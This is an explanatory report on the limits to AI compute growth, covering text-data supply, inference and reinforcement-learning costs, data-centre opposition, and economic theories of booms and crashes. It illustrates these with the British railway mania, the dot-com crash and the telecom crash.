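In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates. The largest known training set had 15 trillion. Developers get the most from a given amount of compute by increasing data and model size together, so 30 times as much data goes with a model 30 times as large and 900 times as much compute. The whole indexed web would therefore support a training run of up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP, 160 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach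 that point around the autumn of 2028.

Images and video could allow training runs about ten times larger, although they may do little for a model's reasoning. Developers can also have a model produce many answers, use software to discard the wrong ones, and train the next model on the rest. Epoch AI guessed that generating data this way would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. It described the idea as very speculative for the main stage of training.

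A shortage of text makes progress in mathematics and programming increasingly expensive. It could be closer to a hard limit in subjects where answers are hard to check, which would fit METR's finding that models did worse on work that requires judgement.

More text may also bring less improvement than it used to. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but assessments didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI's methods lagged behind its rivals', so this one case doesn't show that extra data has stopped helping.

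### Does each improvement cost too much?

Since late 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers can improve these models by doing more reinforcement learning in training or by letting them reason for longer each time they run. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that scaling up reinforcement learning is so inefficient that developers will soon have to depend on longer reasoning.

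Ord compared the gains from more inference and more reinforcement learning using OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, on a mathematics competition for American school students. With 100 times as much inference, the model's score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33 to 66 per cent. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 100², or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning. This estimate is sensitive to small differences in the scores, and using the rounded scores above gives about 4,300 instead.

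Developers could afford such increases at first because they had used very little reinforcement learning before. Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon, so that most gains from this approach will require models to write many times more text. A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for inference every time someone uses it. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord adds that the cost of agents' tasks may be growing even faster than the tasks' length. A reader of the thread pointed to what seems to be OpenAI's answer, that the value of the work is also growing exponentially.

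Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that a new ability can be expensive to use when it first appears, but argues that the price falls quickly. In April 2025 o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell less sharply, by about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs across AI fall five- to tenfold a year. If a new ability takes 100 times as much inference, a tenfold annual fall brings its cost back to the old level in two years, and a fivefold fall does so in just under three.

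Epoch AI also considers the evidence about reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI's charts had few data points, and the company had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis. In a different study, one training method produced more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope that Ord measured would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to about 100-fold, but the study comparing methods used far less compute than o1, so the improvement may not hold at o1's scale.

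Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, since the newest abilities can become more expensive to use while last year's become cheaper. Falling prices are more useful to a hospital or small business that can wait two years than to a laboratory that wants to use the best agents for its own research now. Epoch AI also acknowledges that prices may be falling more slowly than they seem to be, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than on other work.

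Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for training. The 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade works out at 2.7-fold a year, and the eightfold gain in later experiments at only 1.2-fold. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the combined growth is 6.8-fold a year with the first figure and about 3-fold with the second. Both totals would be lower if slower growth in compute also reduced the gains from algorithms.

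Test results in 2026 showed no sign of progress stopping. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But the score has risen in a straight line while developers have multiplied their compute, so each further point still takes more compute than the last. Longer reasoning can't explain all of the recent progress, since GPT-6 Astra also beat forecasts for tasks done without it.

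### Local opposition to data centres

Planners and voters can block a data centre that has money, chips and power. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports figures from Relae, which counts American data-centre projects that stop because of community opposition. Relae found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, with planned investment of $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments refused seven of the 16 and banned another four through zoning rules. Developers withdrew the other five, possibly for more than one reason.

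TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* gives a much larger figure, $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone, against $156 billion for the whole of 2025. But that count includes delayed projects, which may still be built at full size, so the two figures for 2026 don't show that opposition weakened between the first quarter and the third. Both also add up the planned value of projects, some of which might never have gone ahead, and neither shows whether the developer built somewhere else.

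The cancelled projects in Relae's count averaged $4 billion each and totalled $64 billion for the quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion, so the total is less than the cost of two such sites. It is also small compared with the more than $1 trillion that analysts expect four companies to spend in 2027, although developers would have spread the $64 billion over several years.

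Opposition to AI data centres has become a national issue. TechRadar reports that 59 per cent of Americans oppose them in their own community, and that AI companies have started suing over local decisions. McLaren says ballot measures on data centres dominated the November 2026 midterm elections. According to another report on the same site, local data centres had a mixed effect on how rural counties voted, but some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives have since called for a national moratorium on new ones.

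A statewide pause on data center approvals has a much wider effect than one county's refusal, particularly in Texas, where Oracle is building OpenAI's Abilene site. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach a million H100-equivalents in November 2026. A pause on new approvals wouldn't reduce that capacity. Because a large site takes about two years to build, the pause would mostly reduce the compute available in 2028 or later.

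### Which limits would stop growth, slow it or move it

Latency is the only one of the four constraints that depends directly on a law of physics, and it allows runs at least 15 times larger than the 2030 figure. Developers could raise that limit by using larger batches or connecting their chips differently. A lack of text could stop progress on some kinds of work, but better results in programming and mathematics would probably keep developers investing.

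Growth in compute is therefore more likely to slow than to stop. Suppose it falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year in 2027, when training runs stop getting longer, and to 2.5-fold in 2029, when the leading laboratories can no longer take a much larger share of the world's chips. The 2 × 10^29 run would then arrive in early 2030, about a year later than at a steady fivefold pace. The gap would widen quickly after that, because five years of 2.5-fold instead of fivefold growth leaves compute 32 times lower. Waits for grid connections and memory shortages could add further delays, though on-site power stations and smaller data centres spread across several regions would avoid some of them.

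Local refusals mainly move data-centre construction elsewhere. A developer that is refused in one county can apply in another or build abroad. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to have the computing power of 2 million H100 chips by January 2028. A national moratorium in the United States would be much harder to avoid, because most of the world's data-centre capacity is there and companies would need years to replace their planned sites with ones abroad.

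Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend, alongside shortages of chips and energy. Investors can withdraw in weeks, long before any of the physical limits would take effect.

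## Economic theories of why new technologies bring booms and slumps

Investors in new technologies have often withdrawn suddenly after years of rising prices. Economists disagree about whether those investors made a mistake, and whether the crash held the technology back or came just before it spread.

### Perez: a crash between two periods of growth

The economist Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides the spread of a group of related technologies into two periods. During the first, which she calls installation, very high early profits attract financiers, who pay for new companies and infrastructure and force older industries to modernise. The boom becomes a bubble, which collapses and brings a recession. The second period, deployment, is one of broad prosperity, in which industrial companies take the lead from financiers and governments support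 them. The technologies then spread through the whole economy, partly because the infrastructure that investors paid for, such as canals or railways, is still there.

Perez thinks the interruption happens because technology changes faster than laws and institutions. The crash weakens the financiers and gives governments a reason to change the rules. Politics therefore largely determines how soon wide use follows.

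Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, dates five revolutions this way:

| Revolution | Starting event | Boom | Crash and recession | Period of wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's mill, 1771 | Canal mania | 1793–97 | "Great British leap" |
| Steam and railways | The Rocket locomotive, 1829 | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steel plant, 1875 | London-funded building worldwide | 1890–95 | Belle Époque |
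| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | The 1920s | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | Post-war golden age |
| Information technology | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | Internet, then finance and housing | 2000–03, and from 2008 | Not yet |

The recessions lasted two to 13 years by her count. If an AI slump followed the same pattern, heavy use could begin before 2030 or not until about 2040.

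AI hardware may also be a poor match for her older examples, such as canals, which are still usable if customers take ten years to arrive. At the recent pace of improvement in AI chips, a buyer who waited five years would get about seven times as much performance for the same money. After a long recession, the buildings and power connections would still be useful, but most of the chips would not be worth running.

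### Were the phases fitted after the event?

Anyone can divide a history into phases once they know how it ended. Perez admits that the dating is "inevitably fuzzy". The age of steel had several collapses, mostly outside the leading industrial countries, and its period of wide use overlaps the next revolution by more than a decade.

The fifth revolution is the best test of the theory because it was still under way when she published it. According to the technology newsletter Stratechery, her book treated the dot-com crash as the turning point, but she later extended it to include the recession that began in 2008. In 2019 she compared that time to the 1930s and wrote that there had been two frenzies but still no golden age. Counting from 2000, the turning point had by then lasted 19 years, longer than any of the earlier four. If the turning point can be lengthened whenever prosperity fails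 to arrive, almost nothing could prove the theory wrong.

Perez defends her theory by arguing that the same kind of process recurs, though its length varies. Earlier theorists looked for a regular wave of about 50 years in economic growth, which researchers could test with statistics. Perez abandoned this idea partly because it placed the booming 1920s in a downswing. Her account probably describes the 1920s better, but it rests on historical judgement and only five cases, one of them unfinished.

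Whether AI counts as a new revolution also matters, because the two answers lead to almost opposite forecasts for the next twenty years. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) reports that Perez regards AI as an extension of the information technology revolution. The fall in share prices in 2026 would then be one more collapse in a long turning point, and wide use might follow soon. If a sixth revolution instead began with ChatGPT in 2022, the main AI crash would come between 2037 and 2051, since the crash in her table comes 15 to 29 years after the starting event.

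### Pástor and Veronesi: falling prices without a mistake

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains the same rise and fall without assuming that anyone was irrational. The paper won a finance prize and was the subject of a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2025, according to *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

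In their model, a few small companies use a new technology while other companies watch the results. Nobody knows how productive the technology is, and this uncertainty raises the small companies' share prices because growth compounds. A company that grows by 5 per cent a year for 20 years ends up 2.7 times as large. If it is equally likely to grow by 10 per cent a year or not at all, it ends up either 6.7 times as large or the same size, which averages 3.9 times its original size.

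At this stage the risk hardly affects the price, because an investor who owns a little of everything loses almost nothing if one small sector fails. But if the technology does well, the whole economy becomes likely to adopt it, and a disappointment would then hurt everyone at once. Investors want a higher return for a risk they can't avoid by spreading their money, so they apply a higher discount rate, the annual rate at which they mark down future income.

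A higher discount rate can outweigh a rise in expected payments. A payment of $100 due in 20 years is worth about $38 today at a discount rate of 5 per cent. If investors come to expect $150 but discount it at 8 per cent, it is worth about $32.

The core of the model needs five symbols:

- g is investors' best estimate of the productivity gain, measured as extra annual output per unit of capital.
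- s is the standard deviation of their uncertainty about that gain.
- γ measures how strongly they dislike risk.
- κ is the share of capital lost in converting to the new technology.
- A is roughly the number of years over which the gain will build up.

The economy adopts the technology on a large scale if

g ≥ −ln(1 − κ) / A + ½ (γ − 1) A s²

The first term covers the cost of conversion and the second compensates people for the risk. P/B is the market value of the new technology's companies divided by the capital invested in them. At the moment of decision it is given by

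without adoption: ln(P/B) = c + A g + ½ A² s²

with adoption: ln(P/B) = c + A g + ½ A² (1 − 2γ) s²

where c is the same in both cases. Uncertainty, s, raises the price in the first equation. In the second it lowers the price, because γ is greater than 1.

Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4 and κ at 0.1. Investors begin with an uncertainty of 4 percentage points, which falls to about 3.5 after eight years of watching the new companies. With 21 years left in the model, A is 18.2. The calculation then runs as follows:

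- Conversion requires a gain of −ln(0.9) / 18.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points.
- Risk requires another ½ × 3 × 18.2 × 0.0347² = 0.033, or 3.3 points, so the threshold is about 3.9 points.
- The price with adoption, divided by the price without it, is e^(−2γA²s²/2) = e^(−4 × 18.2² × 0.0347²), or about 0.20.

If investors estimate the gain at just above 3.9 points in one economy and just below it in another, expected profits in the two are almost identical. Yet the new companies' shares are worth about 80 per cent less in the economy that adopts the technology. People adopt it anyway because they value the higher expected output more than the loss on their shares.

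Prices usually fall gradually because adoption becomes likely gradually. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, of which about 2 per cent ended in large-scale adoption. In those histories, prices on average rose and then fell for five years, while histories without adoption had no such boom. When they shortened the wait before the adoption decision from eight years to six, the average fall was larger and took only 2.7 years.

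Someone who studies only successful technologies will therefore repeatedly see share prices rise and then crash, although investors at the time could not have predicted either. Across all the simulated histories, shares earned the return investors had expected. The model also predicts that large-scale adoption begins when share prices reach their lowest point.

### Does the evidence fit the model?

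If the model is right, the new companies' shares should become more closely tied to the rest of the market before adoption. Economists measure this with beta, the average percentage change in a share's price when the wider market moves by 1 per cent. The beta of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose from about 1 to 2 between 1997 and 2002. Pástor and Veronesi estimate that the beta of American railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856.

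Pástor and Veronesi also use share prices to help decide when adoption happened, so the test is partly circular. The railway estimates are imprecise because each uses only 36 months of data. A banking panic in 1857 also pushed prices down. Evidence from outside the stock market gives the model some support. American productivity growth rose from about 1 per cent a year in 2002 to 2.5 per cent in 2004, as the model predicts for the years just after adoption. They also cite a study of 252 established firms that launched commercial websites. Firms that did so before March 2000 mainly took on firm-specific risk, while later ones took on more market-wide risk.

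Pástor and Veronesi's model is weakest on investment. It assumes that people invest only a negligible amount in a new technology before adoption, which rules out overbuilding. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge this, point to optical fibre from the 1990s that was still unused when they wrote, and accept that irrational investors could be part of the explanation. The assumption fits AI poorly, because spending on data centres and chips is already large.

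The news in autumn 2026 also fitted the model poorly. In the model, shares fall because the technology has done well enough for everyone to adopt it, whereas investors in AI were worried about the cost of data centres and about OpenAI missing its revenue targets, which are ordinary reasons to expect lower profits. Rising beta would be better evidence for the model than the fall in share prices.

Prices alone can't show whether investors were wrong. Wang and Chen (2026) explain in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that any test of whether investors priced shares correctly also tests the analyst's own valuation. If a share looks too expensive, investors may have overpaid, or the analyst may have misjudged its risk or growth prospects.

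### Roman and Bertolotti: booms that spread between technologies

In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) model booms and slumps as the result of the delay between investing in a product and supplying it. The model does not include share prices. It links several technologies in a network, where demand for one enlarges the market for its neighbours, much as the transistor created markets across the computer industry.

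Each technology has a supply x, a demand y, an investment level z and a market capacity u, which is the most demand its market can support. They change over time as follows:

change in x = b z − d x

change in y = r y (1 − y/u) − α x y

change in z = α x y − c z

change in u = σ × max(0, Σ yₖ − y)

Here Σ yₖ adds up the demand for neighbouring technologies. The other symbols are rates, with these standard values:

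- b (0.025) is how quickly investment turns into supply.
- d (0.05) is how quickly supply runs down.
- r (0.01) is how quickly unmet demand grows or recovers.
- α (0.005) is how readily supply meets demand, and also how strongly those sales attract new investment.
- c (0.05) is how quickly investment fades without new sales.
- σ (0.01) is how strongly demand for related technologies enlarges the market.

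A cycle begins when demand is high and supply is low. Sales attract investment, but that investment takes time to become supply. When the new supply arrives, it uses up demand faster than demand can recover. Sales drop, investment falls, and supply runs down until demand builds up again.

For a single technology with a fixed market capacity of 100, supply dies out when α is below 0.001 because too little investment arrives. When α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles at a steady level. When α is higher, the market goes through regular booms and slumps without any outside shock.

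Links between technologies make the market less stable. With α at 0.001, the network settles down if σ is 0.001 but goes through irregular booms and slumps if σ is 0.005. This may be because the upper threshold for α, in the formula for a single technology, is inversely proportional to market capacity. If capacity grows from 100 to 500, the threshold falls from 0.005 to about 0.001, so a rate of investment that was safe before the market grew now sets off cycles. This explanation is only approximate, because the formula assumes a fixed capacity, while capacity in the network keeps changing.

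The growth in capacity also makes later cycles larger. In the last equation, u can rise but never fall. After a slump, demand is small compared with the enlarged market, so it recovers at nearly its full rate and can climb higher than before. The higher demand then attracts more investment, which produces a larger glut.

The irregular cycles are chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that tiny differences at the start become large ones. Roman and Bertolotti ran the network twice with a difference of 0.01 in starting demand, and the gap between the two paths grew by about 0.1 per cent per unit of time, which would double it in about 700 units. Nobody could forecast the dates of distant slumps in such a market, even with the right equations. The cycles end when demand eventually collapses to zero.

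All these results come from simulations. Roman and Bertolotti chose the values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and did not fit them to AI or any other industry, so a unit of time has no fixed length in years. They found that the chaotic cycles resembled 6.1 million trades in non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership) from 2017 to 2021. This resemblance is weak support for the model, because many different models can produce irregular booms. The cycles also grow partly because the model assumes that market capacity never shrinks.

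They recommend slower investment and stronger diffusion between technologies. This advice doesn't follow easily from the simulations, where raising the diffusion rate is one of the things that sets off the cycles. They answer that open standards would spread the links more evenly, and that networks without dominant hubs can tolerate more diffusion before they become unstable.

In Roman and Bertolotti's model, slumps start with a glut, but in 2026 AI companies were still short of computing capacity. The fall in AI shares that autumn was therefore not the start of such a slump, though one could follow if all the planned data centres open and customers don't come.

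### Why a slump can last after its cause has gone

A recession can also lower productivity for years after demand recovers. Anzoategui, Comin, Gertler and Martinez explain how in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (2019). In their model, inventing a technology and putting it to use are separate activities that both cost money. When sales fall, firms expect less profit from new technology, so they spend less on both. The economy later has fewer technologies in use than it would have had without the recession.

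Leaving out the technologies that become obsolete, the adoption part of the model is

in use next year = in use now + λ × (invented − in use now)

where λ is the share of waiting technologies that firms adopt in a year. It falls in a recession because firms put less effort into adoption.

Suppose researchers invent 10 technologies a year, 50 are waiting to be adopted, and firms adopt a fifth of those waiting each year, so adoption keeps pace with invention. If a recession halves the adoption rate, λ, for two years, firms adopt 5 technologies in the first year and 5.5 in the second, 9.5 fewer in total than they would have without the recession. Once λ returns to a fifth, the shortfall shrinks by a fifth each year, so about half of it remains three years after the recession ends.

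In this example, cuts to research do more lasting damage than delays in adoption, which eventually catches up. If researchers invent 5 technologies a year instead of 10 for two years, the economy stays 10 technologies behind unless later research makes up for them.

Anzoategui and colleagues estimated their full model on American data and concluded that the recession caused a significant part of the productivity slowdown after the 2008 financial crisis. No official statistic measures the pace of adoption for all technologies, so they had to infer it largely from the model. AI could be an exception if firms under pressure adopt it to save on wages. The mechanism also depends on a fall in demand across the economy. A crash confined to AI shares might cut AI research, but it would give a hospital or a bank little reason to delay buying AI.

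### Predictions for the five years after a peak

If October 2026 turns out to be the peak for AI shares, the five years end in autumn 2031. The theories differ most in what they predict about the use of AI. Rapid adoption by established firms while AI shares kept falling would support Pástor and Veronesi. If AI was not heavily used until governments had changed laws and institutions, that would support Perez. A glut of computing capacity followed by deep cuts in investment would look more like the cycles Roman and Bertolotti describe.

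| Theory | Share prices | Investment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | Collapse | Speculative building stops; industrial companies lead the recovery, possibly after more than five years | Spreads more slowly, then takes off once institutions change |
| Pástor and Veronesi | Fall for about three to five years on average, then earn normal returns | No prediction about building; existing firms pay to convert | Large-scale adoption begins as prices reach the bottom |
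| Roman and Bertolotti | Not in the model | Falls after a glut, then rises, often above its earlier peak; no timescale in years | Falls with supply and demand, then recovers; demand eventually collapses if the cycles are chaotic |
| Anzoategui and colleagues | A fall matters if it comes with a recession | Firms cut spending on research and adoption | Keeps growing, but remains below its earlier path for years |

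## Two earlier investment booms: British railways and the internet

British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value after 1845, and American technology shares lost more than three-quarters after March 2000. People still used railways and the internet more every year. Investment in railways kept rising for two years after share prices peaked, while telecom companies cut their investment soon after their shares fell.

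### Railway building outlasted the boom in shares

A company that wanted to build a railway in Britain needed permission from Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Work usually began about a year later and took several more years, so authorised mileage shows how much railway investors hoped to build rather than how much existed. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that Parliament authorised 91 miles in 1843, 2,700 in 1845, a record 4,538 in 1846 and 8 in 1850.

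Parliament authorised about 9,800 miles of railway from 1844 to 1848. The network grew by about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852, so companies built little more than half of the authorised mileage.

Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, date the peak in share prices to 8 August 1845. Their index was 18 per cent lower by the end of November and 66 per cent lower by April 1850. The index Odlyzko uses covers fewer companies and fell by 64 per cent between July 1845 and October 1849.

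Railway shares fell in two stages, with a long pause between them. *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (Campbell, 2010) found that shares in established railways held steady throughout 1846 and began a long decline in January 1847. The drop before the pause was about as large as the fall in the Nasdaq-100 in autumn 2026. An investor in 1846 could easily have thought the worst was over, when most of the loss was still to come.

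Odlyzko gives these yearly figures for the railways themselves:

| Year | Investment, £ million | Miles open | Revenue, £ million | Revenue per mile, £ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 2,044 | 4.5 | 2,202 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 7.5 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
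| 1852 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 15.0 | 2,045 |
| 1855 | 11.3 | 8,280 | 20.5 | 2,476 |

Investors spent £44 million on railways in 1847, about 7 per cent of Britain's economic output and more than twice what the country spent on its armed forces. A financial panic that autumn nearly brought down the banking system but had little effect on railway spending. Even in 1850, with share prices close to their lowest point, investment was higher than in any year before 1845.

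### Shareholders had already promised the money

Building continued largely because investors bought their shares in instalments. They paid a deposit, usually about a tenth of the price, and promised to pay the rest in further payments, known as calls, when the company needed money for construction. Campbell (2010), in *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*, calculated that by the end of 1845 shareholders in the new railways had paid £15.6 million of the £158 million they had promised. That would have fully financed about 18 of the 186 new railway companies then listed on the stock exchange.

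These part-paid shares magnified gains and losses. Suppose an investor has paid £2 towards a £20 share. If the railway is worth 5 per cent more than expected, the investor gains £1, half the deposit. If it is worth 10 per cent less, the investor loses the deposit and still owes £18. In 1845, shares in new railways rose by an average of 107 per cent on their first day of trading, after allowing for the wider market. Campbell estimates that they would have risen by about 7 per cent if buyers had needed to pay in full.

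A company could sue shareholders who ignored a call, or take their shares and sell them. Some shareholders still defaulted, especially when an instalment cost more than the share would be worth afterwards. Even then, only about 19 per cent of the money was unpaid after four months, compared with 8.5 per cent when the instalment was worth paying.

Many investors sold shares to meet the calls, which paid for construction. Across 971 calls, the company's shares did 9.7 per cent worse than the market, on average, in the week of the call. Over five weeks the gap was only 4.7 per cent, which suggests that part of the drop came from forced selling and soon reversed.

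Companies also had a good reason to finish the lines they had started, since an unfinished line earned nothing. But in October 1848 several leading railways announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction, and by 1852 yearly investment was 78 per cent below its peak.

### More traffic and smaller dividends

Railway revenue rose in every year of the slump and more than tripled between 1845 and 1855. Revenue from goods rose almost fivefold. But at first the network grew faster than revenue, so each mile of track earned 27 per cent less in 1848 than in 1845. *The Railway Mania*, a later paper (Odlyzko, 2012), gives different estimates, with revenue per mile falling by 40 per cent between 1845 and 1850.

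These averages include the busy older lines, so they understate how badly the new ones did. Promoters had told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. They cost 50 to 100 per cent more and mostly brought in between £1,000 and £1,500. The East Anglian company expected yearly revenue of about 12 per cent of its construction costs, but in 1855 it was still earning less than 4 per cent, before paying for staff and coal.

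Dividends fell much later than share prices. Campbell found that at the start of 1843, established railways paid dividends of 4.3 per cent on the capital their shareholders had put in. The rate rose to 7.2 per cent in July 1847 and fell to 2.9 per cent by the end of 1850. Promoters of new lines had led investors to expect an average of 7.9 per cent, but those lines were paying 1.9 per cent by the end of 1850.

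Few established railways failed. The number on the share lists fell from 64 at the start of 1843 to 27 at the end of 1850, mainly because companies merged. Most of the failures were projects that never laid any track. The Times counted 1,238 new railway schemes in 1845.

Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 anyone could have worked out from published figures that the planned network would not attract enough traffic to be profitable. Campbell thinks the new shares were not obviously overpriced, given what people knew in 1845. Inexperience is a poor explanation, because Campbell and Turner found that clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors of the time, supplied only 1.2 per cent of the capital. Investors seem to have predicted the next year or two of dividends fairly well but badly misjudged what would happen once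 the network tripled in size.

### Dot-com shares crashed while online sales tripled

The internet boom had two parts that people often treat as one. Dot-com companies sold goods, services or advertising online and needed few lasting assets. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay the cables that carried internet traffic.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the exchange where most dot-coms listed, rose by 86 per cent in 1999. It reached a record close of 5,049 on 10 March 2000, then lost 34 per cent in five weeks. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen to 1,114, down 78 per cent from its peak. It didn't pass its old record until April 2015, and it took longer after adjusting for inflation.

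Webmergers, a firm that tracked the industry, counted at least 225 internet companies that closed or went bankrupt in 2000 and 537 in 2001. But the failure rate was not extraordinary for a new industry. In *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?* (2007), Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller found that nearly half of the dot-coms they studied survived at least five years.

Customers hardly seemed to notice the crash. The table combines year-end index values, Pew Research Center surveys of American adults, and Census Bureau estimates of online retail sales, rounded to roughly the nearest billion dollars.

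| Year | Nasdaq Composite | Adults using the internet | Online retail sales, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,471 | 52% | 28 |
| 2001 | 1,950 | 55% | 34 |
| 2002 | 1,336 | 59% | 45 |
| 2003 | 2,003 | 61% | 58 |
| 2004 | 2,175 | 63% | 74 |
| 2005 | 2,205 | 68% | 92 |
| 2010 | 2,653 | 76% | 170 |

Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value between late 1999 and autumn 2001, but its sales rose from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $8.5 billion in 2005.

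The crash could still have slowed adoption. According to Pew, the share of adults online rose from 14 per cent in 1995 to 52 per cent in 2000, or nearly 8 percentage points a year. It then rose by about 3 points a year until 2005. But adoption that follows an S-shaped curve also slows once half the likely users have joined, so these figures don't show whether the crash contributed to the slowdown.

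### The hundred-day myth and the fibre glut

Telecom companies built networks for traffic that didn't exist. In April 1998 the United States Department of Commerce repeated an estimate from UUNet, one of the largest internet carriers, that traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew about 12.5-fold a year. *Growth in the "New Economy"* cites a careful study which found that traffic on the internet's main long-distance links grew 11-fold a year in 1995 and 1996, but only doubled in 1997 and again in 1998. UUNet's estimate was therefore roughly right for 1995 and 1996, but out of date by the time the department repeated it.

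Internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year until 2000, so it grew about 16-fold from the start of 1997 to the end of 2000. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold. A company that planned its network around the faster rate for those four years would have had more than 1,500 times the capacity it needed.

In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko argues that UUNet's claims from 1998 to 2000 were about the capacity of its network rather than its traffic. Mike O'Dell, the company's chief scientist, said in May 2000 that capacity was doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. At the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling annually. On those figures, UUNet's capacity relative to its traffic was quadrupling every year, so people who took the first figure as a measure of demand thought capacity was short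 when the surplus was growing.

The chairman of the London Internet Exchange said in March 2000 that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so", but the exchange's own public statistics for the previous year show that doubling took more than 200 days.

Odlyzko estimates that new long-distance fibre networks in the United States cost on the order of $100 billion. Relative to the size of the economy, the railway mania was more than ten times larger. Estimates from 2001 and 2002 commonly put the share of this fibre in use below 5 per cent. That figure somewhat exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench costs far more than the glass, and companies sensibly lay many more strands than they need at first. But better equipment let each working strand carry more, so companies could meet new demand without using the spare ones.

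A network using 5 per cent of its capacity would fill up in a little over four years if traffic doubled every year, and in more than seven if traffic grew by 50 per cent a year. Many of the owners had to start repaying their debts much sooner. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* lists WorldCom, Global Crossing and 360networks among the companies that went bankrupt. WorldCom, which owned UUNet, had about $41 billion of debt when it filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, the largest in American history at the time. As well as facing the glut, it had hidden billions of dollars of costs through accounting fraud.

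American telecom companies cut their yearly capital spending by about half between 2000 and 2003. Bond investors were free to stop lending to them, whereas railway shareholders had signed contracts to keep paying. AI companies that depend on new loans or share sales are closer to the telecom companies' position. A hyperscaler that pays out of its own cash can keep spending for longer, and its contracts for chips and data centres may oblige it to.

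### What would be left after an AI crash?

People often say that crashes leave useful assets behind. The railways are the best example, because trains used the new lines for decades and traffic on them kept growing. The fibre eventually proved useful too, and new owners bought it cheaply. Global Crossing listed assets of more than $22 billion when it went bankrupt, but a Singaporean company later bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million. Having paid so little, the new owner could charge much lower prices.

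Still, cheap long-distance fibre doesn't explain most of the growth in internet use straight after the crash. In 2002 many Americans still connected through ordinary telephone lines, and faster home connections needed separate investment in local networks. Online shops needed little capacity, since their pages were mostly text and small pictures.

AI chips lose their value much faster than track or fibre. Wang and Chen say one risk for data-centre developers is not knowing how long their assets will stay useful. But the chips can probably run for years. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 220 unexpected interruptions from faulty processors or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. At that rate, if every fault destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent would fail each year and more than 60 per cent would still work after five years. The share still working should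 be higher than that because many faults do no lasting damage, but Meta's chips were new and older ones may fail more often.

Competition from newer chips is the bigger problem. An owner will keep an old chip running as long as the rent covers its electricity and upkeep. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and its electricity, including cooling, costs 11 cents an hour. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, an old chip's rent falls by about a third a year. It would reach 11 cents after about seven years, or about five and a half if a crash halved rents at the start.

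The owner might switch sooner where power is scarce, because a new chip does more work with the same electricity. The owner's lenders would also lose money long before the chip stopped being worth running.

Some evidence suggests that old AI chips keep earning money. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that the company's A100 chips, a model from 2020, were fully booked, and that it had re-rented a batch of newer H100s at close to the original price. CoreWeave benefits if lenders believe this, but the rise in rental prices in early 2026 also supports it. However, both pieces of evidence come from a time of shortage, and nobody has yet seen what old AI chips earn in a glut.

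Buildings and power connections last much longer, although newer chips may need different cooling.

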